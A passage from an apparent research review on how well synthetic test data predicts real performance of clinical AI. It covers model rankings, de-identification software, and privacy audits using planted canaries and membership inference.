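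The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible system, including one that handles every plain note correctly and fails on every messy note and fax. That system would fail on 10% of the synthetic notes and 43% of the real ones, a gap of exactly 33 points. The actual system failed on only 6% of messy notes in the test, but the bound doesn't depend on that result.

The difference between synthetic and real text may still give a rough warning that a score won't carry over. *Measuring the gap* (Cornelius and Rinaldi, 2026) calculated 24 measures of how far one set of texts differs from another, such as differences in word frequencies. It then compared them with how much performance identifier-finding models lost when trained on synthetic instead of real text. The best measures correlated with the loss at 0.54. In a comparison of more closely related training sets, the correlation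 for vocabulary overlap reached −0.78, meaning that more overlap went with a smaller loss. Measures like these could help someone choose between two synthetic datasets, but they don't convert a failure rate on synthetic records into one for real records.

### How a safeguard can help in the test and harm in the clinic

The mix of notes can also determine whether a safeguard appears to help or harm. Suppose the vendor in the invented example adds a step that deletes any summary sentence whose wording doesn't closely match the source note. On plain notes, this removes false statements and lowers the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.2%. On messy notes, the step can't match the abbreviations, so it also deletes true warnings, and the failure rate rises from 6% to 7%.

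The safeguard lowers the overall failure rate from 1.05% to 0.88% on the synthetic set but raises it from 2.7% to 2.92% at the hospital, before counting any faxes. It would make no overall difference if 23% of the notes were messy. The synthetic test correctly measured the safeguard's effect on both types of note, but the average change it found has the wrong sign for the hospital.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates two causes. One is confounding, where an outside factor influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. The other is an effect that differs between subgroups. Running the same notes with and without the safeguard rules out confounding, but the safeguard's effect may still differ between types of note. If the results were reported by type, the vendor would see the harm and could switch the safeguard off for messy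 notes, which would lower the hospital's failure rate to 2.52%.

Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed only the mix of questions in a test of language models. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and some pairs of models swapped rank.

### Rankings on altered and natural images

Much of the early evidence on whether rankings carry over comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, scored 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used photographs altered with noise, blur or artificial fog, while others used unaltered photographs from new sources.

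A generally better model tends to score higher on everything, so the team wanted to separate robustness from overall quality. They defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under the new condition, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score reach under that condition. A positive value means the model does better under the new condition than its standard score would predict.

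Robustness to altered images was a poor guide to robustness on natural ones. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05 for images subtly altered to fool the model. Robustness to some single alterations, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than robustness to others. But models trained to withstand brightness changes improved little on the natural datasets. A developer who trains a system to withstand synthetic alterations could therefore greatly improve its test score while barely improving how it performs in use.

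*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a more favorable result for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average performance on artificially altered images had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The two studies are compatible because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, which include the general quality that Taori and colleagues had removed. Scores on altered images may show which model is best overall without showing whether a particular safeguard works.

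The correlation between performance in artificial and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and it was 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real darkness. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well even though it looks different. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. How realistic a test looks is a poor guide to whether it predicts real performance, which is also a reason not to rely on physicians' opinions of synthetic charts.

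Miller and colleagues studied more generally how a model's accuracy on one dataset relates to its accuracy on another. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and on a later reconstruction of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Accuracy was lower on the reconstruction, but by a predictable amount, so a score on one dataset can be a poor estimate of accuracy on another and still rank models in the right order.

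One exception was a medical dataset in which models had to find tumors in slides of breast cancer tissue. The new slides came from a hospital that stained and photographed tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from the new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals therefore didn't predict which of the best models would fail at the new hospital.

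Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. Medical data seem especially prone to this because their labels often come from software that searches written reports, as with the NIH X-rays.

### Rankings of language models on clinical text

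Clinical evidence fits the pattern that synthetic tests reliably predict how models rank, but not their rates. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven language models on extracting facts such as tumor grade from breast cancer pathology reports. They used 864 synthetic cases and 90 real reports, in which clinical experts had marked 6,651 facts.

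| Model | Facts found, synthetic | Facts found, real |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Chance alone would produce that once in 5,040 tries, although the third and fourth models are practically tied on the real reports. But every model did worse on the real reports. The best one missed 12.3% of the facts there, compared with 2.2% in the synthetic cases. Hart and Bergamaschi report drops of 11 to 32 points, but their synthetic scores also include credit for recognizing that a fact is absent. The table uses the same measure for both kinds of record, which gives drops of 10 to 28 points.

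On the scale that Miller and colleagues used, a straight line explains about 99% of the variation across the seven models. An eighth model that found 94% of the facts in the synthetic cases would probably find about 74% in the real reports. This forecast is possible only because experts first annotated 90 real reports, and it applies only to similar reports.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found something similar for language models that check clinical notes for omissions. The benchmark removed one fact from each note. On notes from a real vendor, the judges' detection rates and false alarm rates both rose steeply, so neither rate carried over. But the better of two judging methods on the benchmark was also better on the real notes, where it detected more omissions with half as many false alarms once the thresholds had been reset. The real notes were also harder to score,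 with an average of 2.0 missing facts against 1.1 in the benchmark. The share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "worth reporting", so failure rates from two tests are comparable only if both define failure in the same way.

Results outside medicine are mixed. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether language models notice when a scientific paper and its computer code disagree. Performance on planted disagreements correlated with performance on real ones at 0.94, and the paper recommends using planted cases to compare models and real cases to measure absolute performance. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found weaker agreement. It compared rankings from synthetic requests with rankings from real user requests for 20 kinds of work, and the average rank correlation was 0.67.

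Even rewording a test's questions can change how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowers most models' scores but largely preserves their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared rankings before and after rewording using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. After changes in sentence structure, tau was 0.99 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 0.87 on AMEGA, a test of medical guidelines. A tau of 0.87 means that about one in 15 pairs of models switched order.

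### When a model writes the test

Synthetic tests rank systems least reliably when the model that wrote the test is related to one of the systems being ranked. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that look up documents and then answer a question from them. GPT-4o wrote up to 100 questions for each of four document collections, and the researchers compared how the systems ranked on these questions with how they ranked on questions written by humans.

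The synthetic questions worked well for choosing search settings, such as how many passages to retrieve. Tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, averaged 0.84 with the best scoring method. The questions worked badly for choosing which language model should write the answer, and on some measures they reversed the ranking. Each ranking had only four or five systems, so a single swap changes tau a lot and the exact figures are not very reliable.

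Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the synthetic questions were more specific than real users' questions, which were often vague, and because the style of the reference answers may have favored certain models. The synthetic questions were also easier, partly because a single passage was often enough to answer them.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found a more direct sign of favoritism. Search systems generally scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and those built on the same language model that created the test gained an extra advantage.

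Miller and colleagues' theory of their straight lines helps explain this. In their mathematical model, the line appears when the difference between the two datasets doesn't depend on which AI models are being compared. A test written by GPT-4o differs from real data in ways that probably favor GPT-4o and related models. The seven models in the pathology study may have kept their order partly because none of them had such a connection to the test cases, though the study doesn't settle this.

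*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address whether their scores are related to performance in clinical use.

### Generating patients from a real test set

A real test set can also give the wrong answer because it is too small. If a model is correct for 80% of patients in a minority group, but the test set includes only 20 of them, chance will typically shift the measured accuracy by about nine percentage points. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that generated patients can give a more accurate estimate, and theirs is probably the strongest argument for synthetic test sets.

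3S Testing trains a generator on the real test set, uses it to produce as many synthetic patients of the desired kind as the tester wants, and runs the model on them. The generator has no extra information about the minority group, but it learns how the variables are related across the whole dataset and applies those relationships to the small group. For example, if high blood pressure raises risk by a similar amount in everyone, the generator can learn this mostly from the majority. This makes the estimate for the group steadier, and the estimate is also accurate if the group resembles the rest.

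The team checked the method against large real datasets they had held back. For groups defined by two traits, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with generated patients and 20.3 with the real test set alone. That is a clear improvement, but 12 points is still a large error for a safety test.

The results were more impressive for a change of country. The team trained seven kinds of model to predict death among American prostate cancer patients and estimated how accurate each would be in Britain. They assumed the tester knew the British distribution of only a few variables, such as age. They drew those variables from the British figures and used a generator trained on American patients to fill in the rest of each synthetic record.

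| Source of the estimate | Average error in estimated British accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated patients | 2.3 points |
| American test set, unchanged | 25.8 points |
| American patients, resampled to match Britain | 18.0 points |
| Reweighting, using British records without outcomes | 21.5 points |

Testing on the generated patients also ranked the models correctly, while testing on the American test set or the resampled patients did not. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the failure of resampling to scarce data. They explain that where few American patients resemble the British ones, resampling draws the same few repeatedly. Relying on six failures in messy notes is a milder form of the same problem.

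The method assumes that among patients who match on the known variables, everything else follows the same pattern in both countries. A tester can't check this without British outcomes. The assumption failed when the tester knew only one British variable, and the estimates were worse. The method can therefore adjust for a different mix of patient types, but not for differences between the countries within a type. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the team selected patients so that half of them had died, while 94% survived in the full American dataset. All the data came from tables, so the results may not apply to a language model that reads notes.

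Large errors also remained in particular groups. In one test of a model's accuracy across racial groups, the estimate was off by 0.3 points for the largest group but by 17.6 points for a group that made up 9% of the data. Three smaller groups had errors of one to three points, so group size alone doesn't explain the large error. The choice of generator mattered even more. A second generator looked only slightly less faithful, with a distance from the real data of 0.09 instead of 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match, but its errors ranged from 16 to 27 points across the five groups.

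To warn users about such errors, van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators and measured how far their estimates differed. For groups with fewer than ten real patients, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the team advises collecting more data for those groups. Comparing generators won't reveal a mistake they all share, though. If the real test set contains no faxed scans, none of the generators will produce one, and their estimates may agree closely on a failure rate that is too low.

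## Tests of software that removes names and other identifiers

Before a hospital shares notes with researchers, it usually runs them through a de-identifier, a program that removes names and other identifiers. Any name the program misses could expose a patient. Hospitals can't publish their patients' real names, so the identifiers that the software has to find in public test sets are invented, and often the notes around them are too. Researchers have compared synthetic and real records more directly in tests of de-identifiers than in any other privacy test.

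### How a de-identifier works and how testers score it

The oldest de-identifiers follow rules. They look up words in lists of first names, towns and hospitals, and search for patterns such as the digits and slashes of a date. Most newer ones learn from notes in which people have marked every identifier. They split a note into words or parts of words, label each one (for example, as "start of a date", "continuation of a date" or "not an identifier"), then join neighboring pieces into whole identifiers. A large language model can do the same job from written instructions.

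Many systems add a clean-up step, which might extend a detected date from "3 March" to "3 March 2021" if the program missed the year. Finally, the program deletes each identifier, masks it or replaces it with an invented surrogate. Surrogates give some protection against mistakes, because a real name that the program missed is harder to spot among invented names than among blanks.

Identifier recall is the share of identifying text that the software finds. Some researchers count whole identifiers and others count characters. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, count characters and leave out those that identify nobody, such as the "Dr." before a name. If $G$ is the set of identifying characters in the test notes and $R$ is the set of characters that the software removes, then

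$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

A program could achieve perfect recall by deleting every word, so testers also measure over-redaction, the share of ordinary text that it removes. Let $D$ be all the text and $S$ the full marked identifiers, including titles and punctuation. Then

$$\text{over-redaction} = \frac{|R \setminus S|}{|D \setminus S|}$$

The 300 test notes from Antwerp University Hospital contained 42,093 identifying characters and 524,541 characters of ordinary text. The best system had a recall of 98.9%, so it missed roughly 460 identifying characters. It also removed 1,236 characters of ordinary text, an over-redaction rate of 0.24%.

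Many studies instead report precision, the share of detected items that really are identifiers, and combine it with recall in the F-measure:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F-measure gives equal weight to precision and recall, although a missed name is usually much worse for privacy than a needlessly deleted word. It can therefore improve while privacy gets worse. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (Brundage, 2026) tested software that removes identifiers from animal clinics' notes, after training it on a mixture of real and synthetic notes. The F-measure was highest, at 0.888, when none of the synthetic notes contained identifiers. But that version missed at least one identifier in 3.39% of real test notes, compared with 3.09% when all the synthetic notes contained identifiers.

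High recall can still leave many notes unsafe, because one missed name may be enough to identify a patient. The Antwerp hospital notes have about 14 identifiers each. Software that found 99% of identifiers and missed the rest at random would leave at least one in 13% of such notes. In notes with 40 identifiers, about the average in the team's general-practice sample, the figure would be 33%. A test on short synthetic notes with few identifiers can therefore underestimate the share of real notes that will still contain one.

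### Swapping real identifiers for invented ones

Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, ran an early and unusually clear comparison. They took records of more than 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and made a second version with surrogate identifiers. They then trained an open-source de-identifier on each version and tested it on both. These are the F-measures:

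| | Tested on real records | Tested on records with surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on real records** | 0.960 | 0.862 |
| **Trained on records with surrogates** | 0.728 | 0.980 |

A synthetic test can overestimate or underestimate how well software performs on real records, depending on what the software was trained on. The version trained on real records scored 0.862 on surrogates, which was too low, as it scored 0.960 on real records. The version trained on surrogates scored 0.980 on surrogates, far too high an estimate of its performance on real records. The synthetic test therefore ranked this version first, although it did worse than the other on real records.

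For the software trained on surrogates, the F-measure fell by a quarter between the two tests, while accuracy fell only from 0.998 to 0.942. Accuracy is the share of all words that the software labels correctly. Most words in a medical record are not identifiers, so the accuracy figures alone would have hidden most of the problem.

Yeniterzi and colleagues explain that the replacement step made the identifiers too regular. Berg, Chomutare and Dalianis (2019), in *Building a De-identification System for Real Swedish Clinical Text*, repeated the experiment on notes from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and found the same pattern. Their better method had an F-measure of 0.895 when they trained and tested it on real notes, and 0.942 when they used surrogates for both. Training on real notes and testing on surrogates gave 0.819. Training on surrogates and testing on real notes gave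 0.615, with recall of only 50%. However, the team counted an identifier as found only if the software marked its exact boundaries, so some of those counted as missed were partly covered.

Most of the damage came from a few types of identifier:

| Identifier | Recall on surrogates | Recall on real identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Last names | 97.6% | 38.9% |
| Full dates | 86.3% | 22.0% |
| Health care units | 87.5% | 16.3% |
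| Parts of dates | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Ages | 68.1% | 81.3% |

*All figures are for software trained on notes with surrogates.*

Only 15% of the last names in the surrogate notes were unique, against 86% in the real notes, so the software had been trained on too few different names to recognize unfamiliar ones. The surrogate dates had eight digits instead of the six in real dates. The invented care units had more general names than the real ones, and none was an infirmary, although infirmaries were common in the real notes. These differences fit the finding by Cornelius and Rinaldi that software performance drops less when synthetic and real text share more vocabulary.

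Some of these faults are easy to fix. Berg and colleagues point out that simple pattern-matching rules would catch many of the dates. More careful surrogates would also help. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used such surrogates in *SHIELD*, a collection of 1,381 notes from Stanford. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days and gave each identification number a surrogate of the same length and structure. Only the identifiers are invented, although the S in the name stands for "synthetic". This kind of replacement should prevent a mismatch like the one between six-digit and eight-digit dates. It is harder to invent hospital departments as varied as the real ones.

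### Fully synthetic notes against hospital and general-practice notes

The clinical text in both of those experiments was real, but Hellemans and colleagues compared real notes with fully synthetic ones. They trained two small models of the same design, one on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other on 6,493 synthetic Dutch notes. To make the synthetic notes, they combined clinical scenarios derived from Synthea with invented Belgian names and addresses, and had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, do most of the writing.

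The team then tested both models and seven other systems on 300 new synthetic notes, 300 real hospital notes and 100 real notes from a Belgian general practice. Every system used the same clean-up step and the patients' and caregivers' names stored with the notes. The table gives identifier recall for four of the nine systems. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose language model that the team ran locally, and "deidentify" is an older Dutch program.

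| System | Synthetic notes | Hospital notes | General-practice notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic notes | 99.8% | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Trained on hospital notes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| deidentify | 76.7% | 86.4% | 68.6% |

The differences look larger when measured by what the software missed. The model trained on synthetic notes missed 0.2% of identifying characters in synthetic notes, but 3.9% in hospital notes and 9.7% in general-practice notes.

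The model trained on hospital notes missed 3.4% of the identifying text in synthetic notes, compared with 1.1% in real notes from its own hospital and 13.0% in real notes from the general practice. The synthetic test therefore overestimated how much the model would miss at the hospital and underestimated how much it would miss at the general practice.

The ranking also differed between sets of notes. The model trained on synthetic notes came first on the synthetic and general-practice notes, but the model trained on hospital notes came first at the hospital. Qwen3-8B's recall was 14 points higher than deidentify's on synthetic notes, but two points lower at the hospital and eight points lower at the general practice. Hellemans and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as brittle on the structured formatting of real notes. Recall alone makes deidentify look too good, though, because at the general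 practice it also deleted 5.7% of the ordinary text, compared with 0.3% for Qwen3-8B.

The ranking of all nine systems on the synthetic notes was fairly close to their rankings on the real notes. Of the 36 pairs of systems, eight switched order between the synthetic notes and the hospital notes, seven between the synthetic notes and the general-practice notes, and five between the two sets of real notes. A buyer choosing a system for the general practice would have done only slightly better with a ranking from the hospital notes than with one from the synthetic notes.

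One part of the software failed only on real notes. After finding a date or an age, the software follows fixed rules to replace it with a shifted or less exact one. To test this step alone, the researchers gave it the correct location of every date and age. It failed on none of the 1,693 in the synthetic notes, 14 of 1,798 (0.8%) in the hospital notes and 36 of 1,219 (3.0%) in the general-practice notes. Most of the failures involved formats that were invalid or that the rules did not support. A likely explanation for the difference is that the same team wrote the rules and designed the synthetic notes, with the same date formats in mind for both. Training can't explain it, because this step doesn't learn from examples.

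### When synthetic training notes work better than real ones

On the general-practice notes, the model trained only on synthetic notes found more identifiers than the one trained on thousands of real notes, by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.2). Hellemans and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one hospital's notes learns that hospital's habits along with the task. In their synthetic notes, they deliberately varied how names, dates and ages were written.

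The researchers tested this explanation by changing one feature of the notes at a time, such as the capitalization of names or the format of dates. When they changed the format of patients' names in the synthetic notes, recall fell by 19.2 points for the model trained on hospital notes. The largest drop for the model trained on synthetic notes, in any of the three sets, was 4.6 points. On average, the changes lowered recall by 3.0 points for the model trained on hospital notes and 1.3 points for the one trained on synthetic notes.

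However, at the general practice, the model trained on synthetic notes deleted 1.22% of the ordinary text, about four times as much as the other model. Some of its extra recall may come from marking more text. It was also worse at classifying the identifiers it found, choosing the right category 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the other model. These errors matter when the software has to replace identifiers, because a program that mistakes a date for something else won't shift it correctly.

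Software trained on real notes did better than software trained mostly on synthetic ones when the test notes came from the same source as the real training notes. In Brundage's experiment, software trained only on real notes missed at least one identifier in 3.64% of real test notes. The figure rose to 5.45% when synthetic notes replaced 95% of the training set. Only 29% of the test notes contained any identifiers, so among those notes, the share with a missed identifier rose from about one in eight to almost one in five. The F-measure fell only from 0.847 to 0.820.

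Brundage also measured how the synthetic notes differed from the real ones. Every synthetic note with identifiers included the name of a person or animal, but 23% of the real test notes with identifiers contained only other details, such as a date or a clinic. No synthetic note mentioned the same identifier twice, while about 15% of the real ones did. These gaps would also weaken a test, since software that catches a name at its first mention but misses it at the second would get a perfect score on such synthetic notes.

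Training on two sources of text can work better than training on either alone. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, Lehmann and Werthebach (2026) trained a German model on synthetic hospital letters and tested it on GraSCCo, a small public collection of letters that medical experts wrote to resemble real ones. The model had an F-measure of 99.7% on letters from the same generator as its training data, but found only 84% of the identifying characters in GraSCCo. A model trained on other GraSCCo letters found 95.5%, and one trained on the synthetic letters first and then on GraSCCo found 97.5%. All of these letters are invented, so the drop to 84% shows that performance can fall even between two sets of synthetic text.

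### Limits of the Antwerp comparison

The Antwerp team used the same workflow to generate its synthetic training and test notes. The score of 99.8% therefore measures how well the model handles text like its training notes, and Hellemans and colleagues say it is not an estimate of performance on real notes. The synthetic ranking is also less fair because the other systems did not have this advantage.

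The answer keys are another weakness. Two physician-researchers independently labelled the identifiers in the hospital notes and then settled their disagreements, but only one of them labelled the synthetic and general-practice notes. He had also developed the software and the labelling guidelines. If he missed an identifier, a program that missed it too would not be penalized, so some of the differences in results between the three sets may come from the labelling. All the hospital notes came from one hospital, and all the general-practice notes from one practice.

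Synthetic notes don't guarantee a correct answer key either. Lehmann and Werthebach had a program insert the identifiers so that it could record exactly where each one was, but their checks still flagged possible unmarked identifiers in 91 of 1,150 letters, which they discarded. The most common problem was an age that the language model had made up and written directly into the text. Without the checks, the test would have counted the correct removal of such an age as over-redaction.

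Hellemans and colleagues also trained an English model on synthetic notes and tested it on two sets of synthetic text from other teams. Its recall was 99.7% on a set of clinical notes and 98.9% on a set of short search queries designed to be difficult. This is better evidence than a test on the team's own notes, but the team has not tested the model on real English notes. Other systems scored very differently on the two sets. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 96.3% of the identifying text in the notes and 63.5% in the queries, and a vendor could truthfully report either figure as its recall on synthetic medical text.

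### How much recall falls between real institutions

Software also performs worse when it moves from one real institution to another, and that drop can be compared with the drop from synthetic to real records. *Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* (2006) found that a program for pathology reports removed between 94.7% and 99.0% of identifiers, depending on the institution. The share it missed was about five times as high at the worst site as at the best.

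In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on i2b2, a widely used collection of notes from the hospital group Partners Healthcare. Recall was 94.0% on other i2b2 notes and 82.7% on notes from the University of Florida. Part of that drop may be due to the surrogate (made-up) identifiers in the i2b2 notes rather than the change of hospital. An improved version, with added word features and lists of names, reached 87.1% in Florida, and further training on a few hundred local notes raised that to 91.1%.

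The next table compares these losses with the earlier ones. The studies count missed identifiers differently, so the two figures in each row are easier to compare with each other than with figures in other rows.

| Software | Familiar test notes | New test notes | Missed, familiar | Missed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellemans and colleagues, hospital training | Same hospital | General practice | 1.1% | 13.0% |
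| Yang and colleagues | i2b2, with surrogates | Florida | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| Hellemans and colleagues, synthetic training | Synthetic | Hospital | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Hellemans and colleagues, synthetic training | Synthetic | General practice | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| Berg and colleagues, surrogate training | Same hospital, with surrogates | Same hospital, real identifiers | 7.8% | 50.2% |

The performance of the Antwerp model trained on synthetic notes fell by fewer percentage points on real notes than the hospital model's did in a general practice. The Stockholm software's performance fell far more, even though the clinical text around the identifiers was real. This suggests, but only tentatively, that varied identifiers matter more than realistic clinical prose for finding identifiers, because the two teams worked in different languages and the Antwerp models are a much newer kind of software.

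Recall also differs widely between types of identifier, which the overall figure doesn't show. Posada and colleagues trained a model on Stanford notes that a larger language model had labeled. When they tested it on i2b2 instead of the *SHIELD* notes, recall fell only from 90% to 85% for doctors' names and from 88% to 79% for patients' names, but from 79% to 39% for hospital names. Recall for hospital names was 2% on a collection of radiology reports, also from Stanford, but much of that drop may be an artifact. The two collections define their categories differently, and the researchers counted items originally labeled as vendors in the radiology reports as "hospitals".

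Institution names were also a weak point in the other studies. They were the hardest type of identifier for the Stockholm software when it moved from surrogates to real ones. At the Antwerp hospital, the model trained on synthetic notes found 99.7% of the identifying text in dates and 98.2% in patients' names, but only 77.0% in the names of health care organizations. The model trained on the hospital's own notes found 94.7% of the text in organization names. Local names for wards, clinics and departments are difficult to invent without having seen them, and a synthetic test that leaves them out will miss one of the software's most common failures.

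## Tests of whether models leak personal data

Even after de-identification, a hospital's notes can contain missed names and rare combinations of illnesses that identify a patient. A model can leak such information by repeating records it memorized in training or by passing on records it reads while doing a task. For example, an assistant that books a patient's appointment might tell the clinic about an old psychiatric admission unrelated to the visit. Testers can study both kinds of leak with invented data.

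### Planting a canary in the training data

A canary is an invented record that a tester plants in training data to see whether the trained model gives it away. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2019. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model trained on its notes would memorize six-digit access codes. The test has four steps:

1. The tester picks a random code, such as 482915, and writes a sentence that contains it.
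2. The tester adds the sentence to the training notes, once or several times, and trains the model as usual.
3. The tester calculates how probable the trained model makes the sentence with each of the million possible codes in it.
4. The tester ranks the codes from most to least probable and looks up the position of the planted one.

The result is the canary's exposure, measured in bits:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{canary's rank})$$

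If the planted code ranks first among a million, its exposure is 19.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits, and an attacker who tries codes in the model's order will need 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of about 500,000 when guessing at random. If the model memorized nothing, the code's rank would be random, so its exposure would be below 1 bit half the time and would reach 10 bits only about once in 1,000 tests.

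Membership inference is an easier attack. The attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data. That can be sensitive in itself, because if a developer trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score a text $c$ by how much more probable it became during training:

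$$s(c) = \log P_{\text{after}}(c) - \log P_{\text{before}}(c)$$

The subtraction matters because a probable sentence such as "The patient denies chest pain" would score high on the first term alone, whether or not it was in the training notes. The tester compares the scores of texts from the training data with those of similar texts that were not in it. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

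Canaries allow a fair comparison between records a model was trained on and records it wasn't. Mitchell's team created 6,000 canaries of each kind and put a random half into the training data, so only training could explain a difference between the halves. Real records allow an equally fair comparison only if someone split them at random before training. If the records left out are all from a later year, for example, an attack may only be detecting the year.

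### Odd canaries and ordinary records

Testers often make canaries odd because a model is more likely to memorize odd text and less likely to produce it for any other reason. Odd canaries therefore test something close to the worst case, such as a patient whose record looks like nobody else's. It is less clear what they show about patients with more typical records.

Mitchell and colleagues compared several kinds of canary on the Enron emails, a public archive of about 517,000 real messages from a failed energy company. Some were real emails the team set aside. Others were strings of random word fragments, or short introductions giving an invented person's name, age, address and phone number. The team also had a language model write fake Enron emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random. These emails ranged from plausible to nearly unreadable.

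The high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect in the trained model. Random fragments were harder to detect unless the team planted them 30 times, so a canary can be too unusual to detect easily. The training method adjusted only a small set of added weights, which probably left too little capacity to memorize pure noise.

The team then trained a smaller model with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that the result would be roughly the same without that record. They deliberately added too little noise to give a meaningful guarantee. They counted a leak as worrying if an attack could identify 75% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. Only high-temperature emails met that threshold, so an auditor who used the real emails or the invented introductions would have missed the problem.

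The result for real emails is probably a better forecast for someone who writes ordinary emails, while the high-temperature canaries are a better guide for the person in the archive whose messages are strangest. Testers usually have to protect that person too, which is a good reason to use odd canaries. But if one of these canaries leaks, they still don't know how many real people are at risk.

### When the hospital releases only synthetic text

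Odd canaries can also make a leak look smaller than it is. If a hospital trains a generator on its charts and releases only the synthetic notes, those notes can still contain details of real patients. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers test synthetic data for leaks before anyone uses or shares it.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied this situation with film reviews and news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each collection and planted about half of them in it, 12 times each. A language model trained on each collection then wrote synthetic reviews or articles. One attacker could examine the model, and another saw only the synthetic text. The table gives the AUC of membership inference for each attacker.

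| Canaries | Attacker has the model | Attacker has only the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, real | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| Film reviews, odd | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| News, real | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| News, odd | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The odd canaries were almost perfectly detectable in the model but harder to detect in the synthetic text than real reviews or articles were. A model prompted for a film review writes something like a normal one, and a bizarre sentence it memorized has little influence on the result. For the oddest canaries, the attack on the synthetic text did barely better than chance. An audit that relied on odd canaries could pass synthetic notes that leak information about ordinary patients. The comparison for film reviews is slightly uneven because the real canaries had 30 words and the odd ones had 50.

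Meeus and colleagues got better results from canaries that began like normal text and ended strangely. In a further test on film reviews, the best of these had an AUC of 0.760, against 0.673 for canaries that were odd throughout. Synthetic text still leaked much less than the model did. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model.

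The attack in that study relied on how often pairs of words occur together. Mitchell's team used a stronger attack, which trained a second model on the synthetic emails and looked for traces of the canaries in it, and this changed part of the conclusion. High-temperature emails were again the easiest to detect, and random fragments the hardest. With the older word-pair attack, canaries with an ordinary opening were easier to detect, as Meeus's team had found. A reassuring audit can therefore mean that little leaked, that the canaries were the wrong kind or that the attack was too weak.

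### Looking for real names as well

Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, both planted canaries and searched for real identifiers, so their results show whether the two methods agree. They trained one small language model on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, which had placeholders such as a numbered hospital, and another on notes by child-protection workers in an American county, which still contained real names. The models then wrote synthetic notes.

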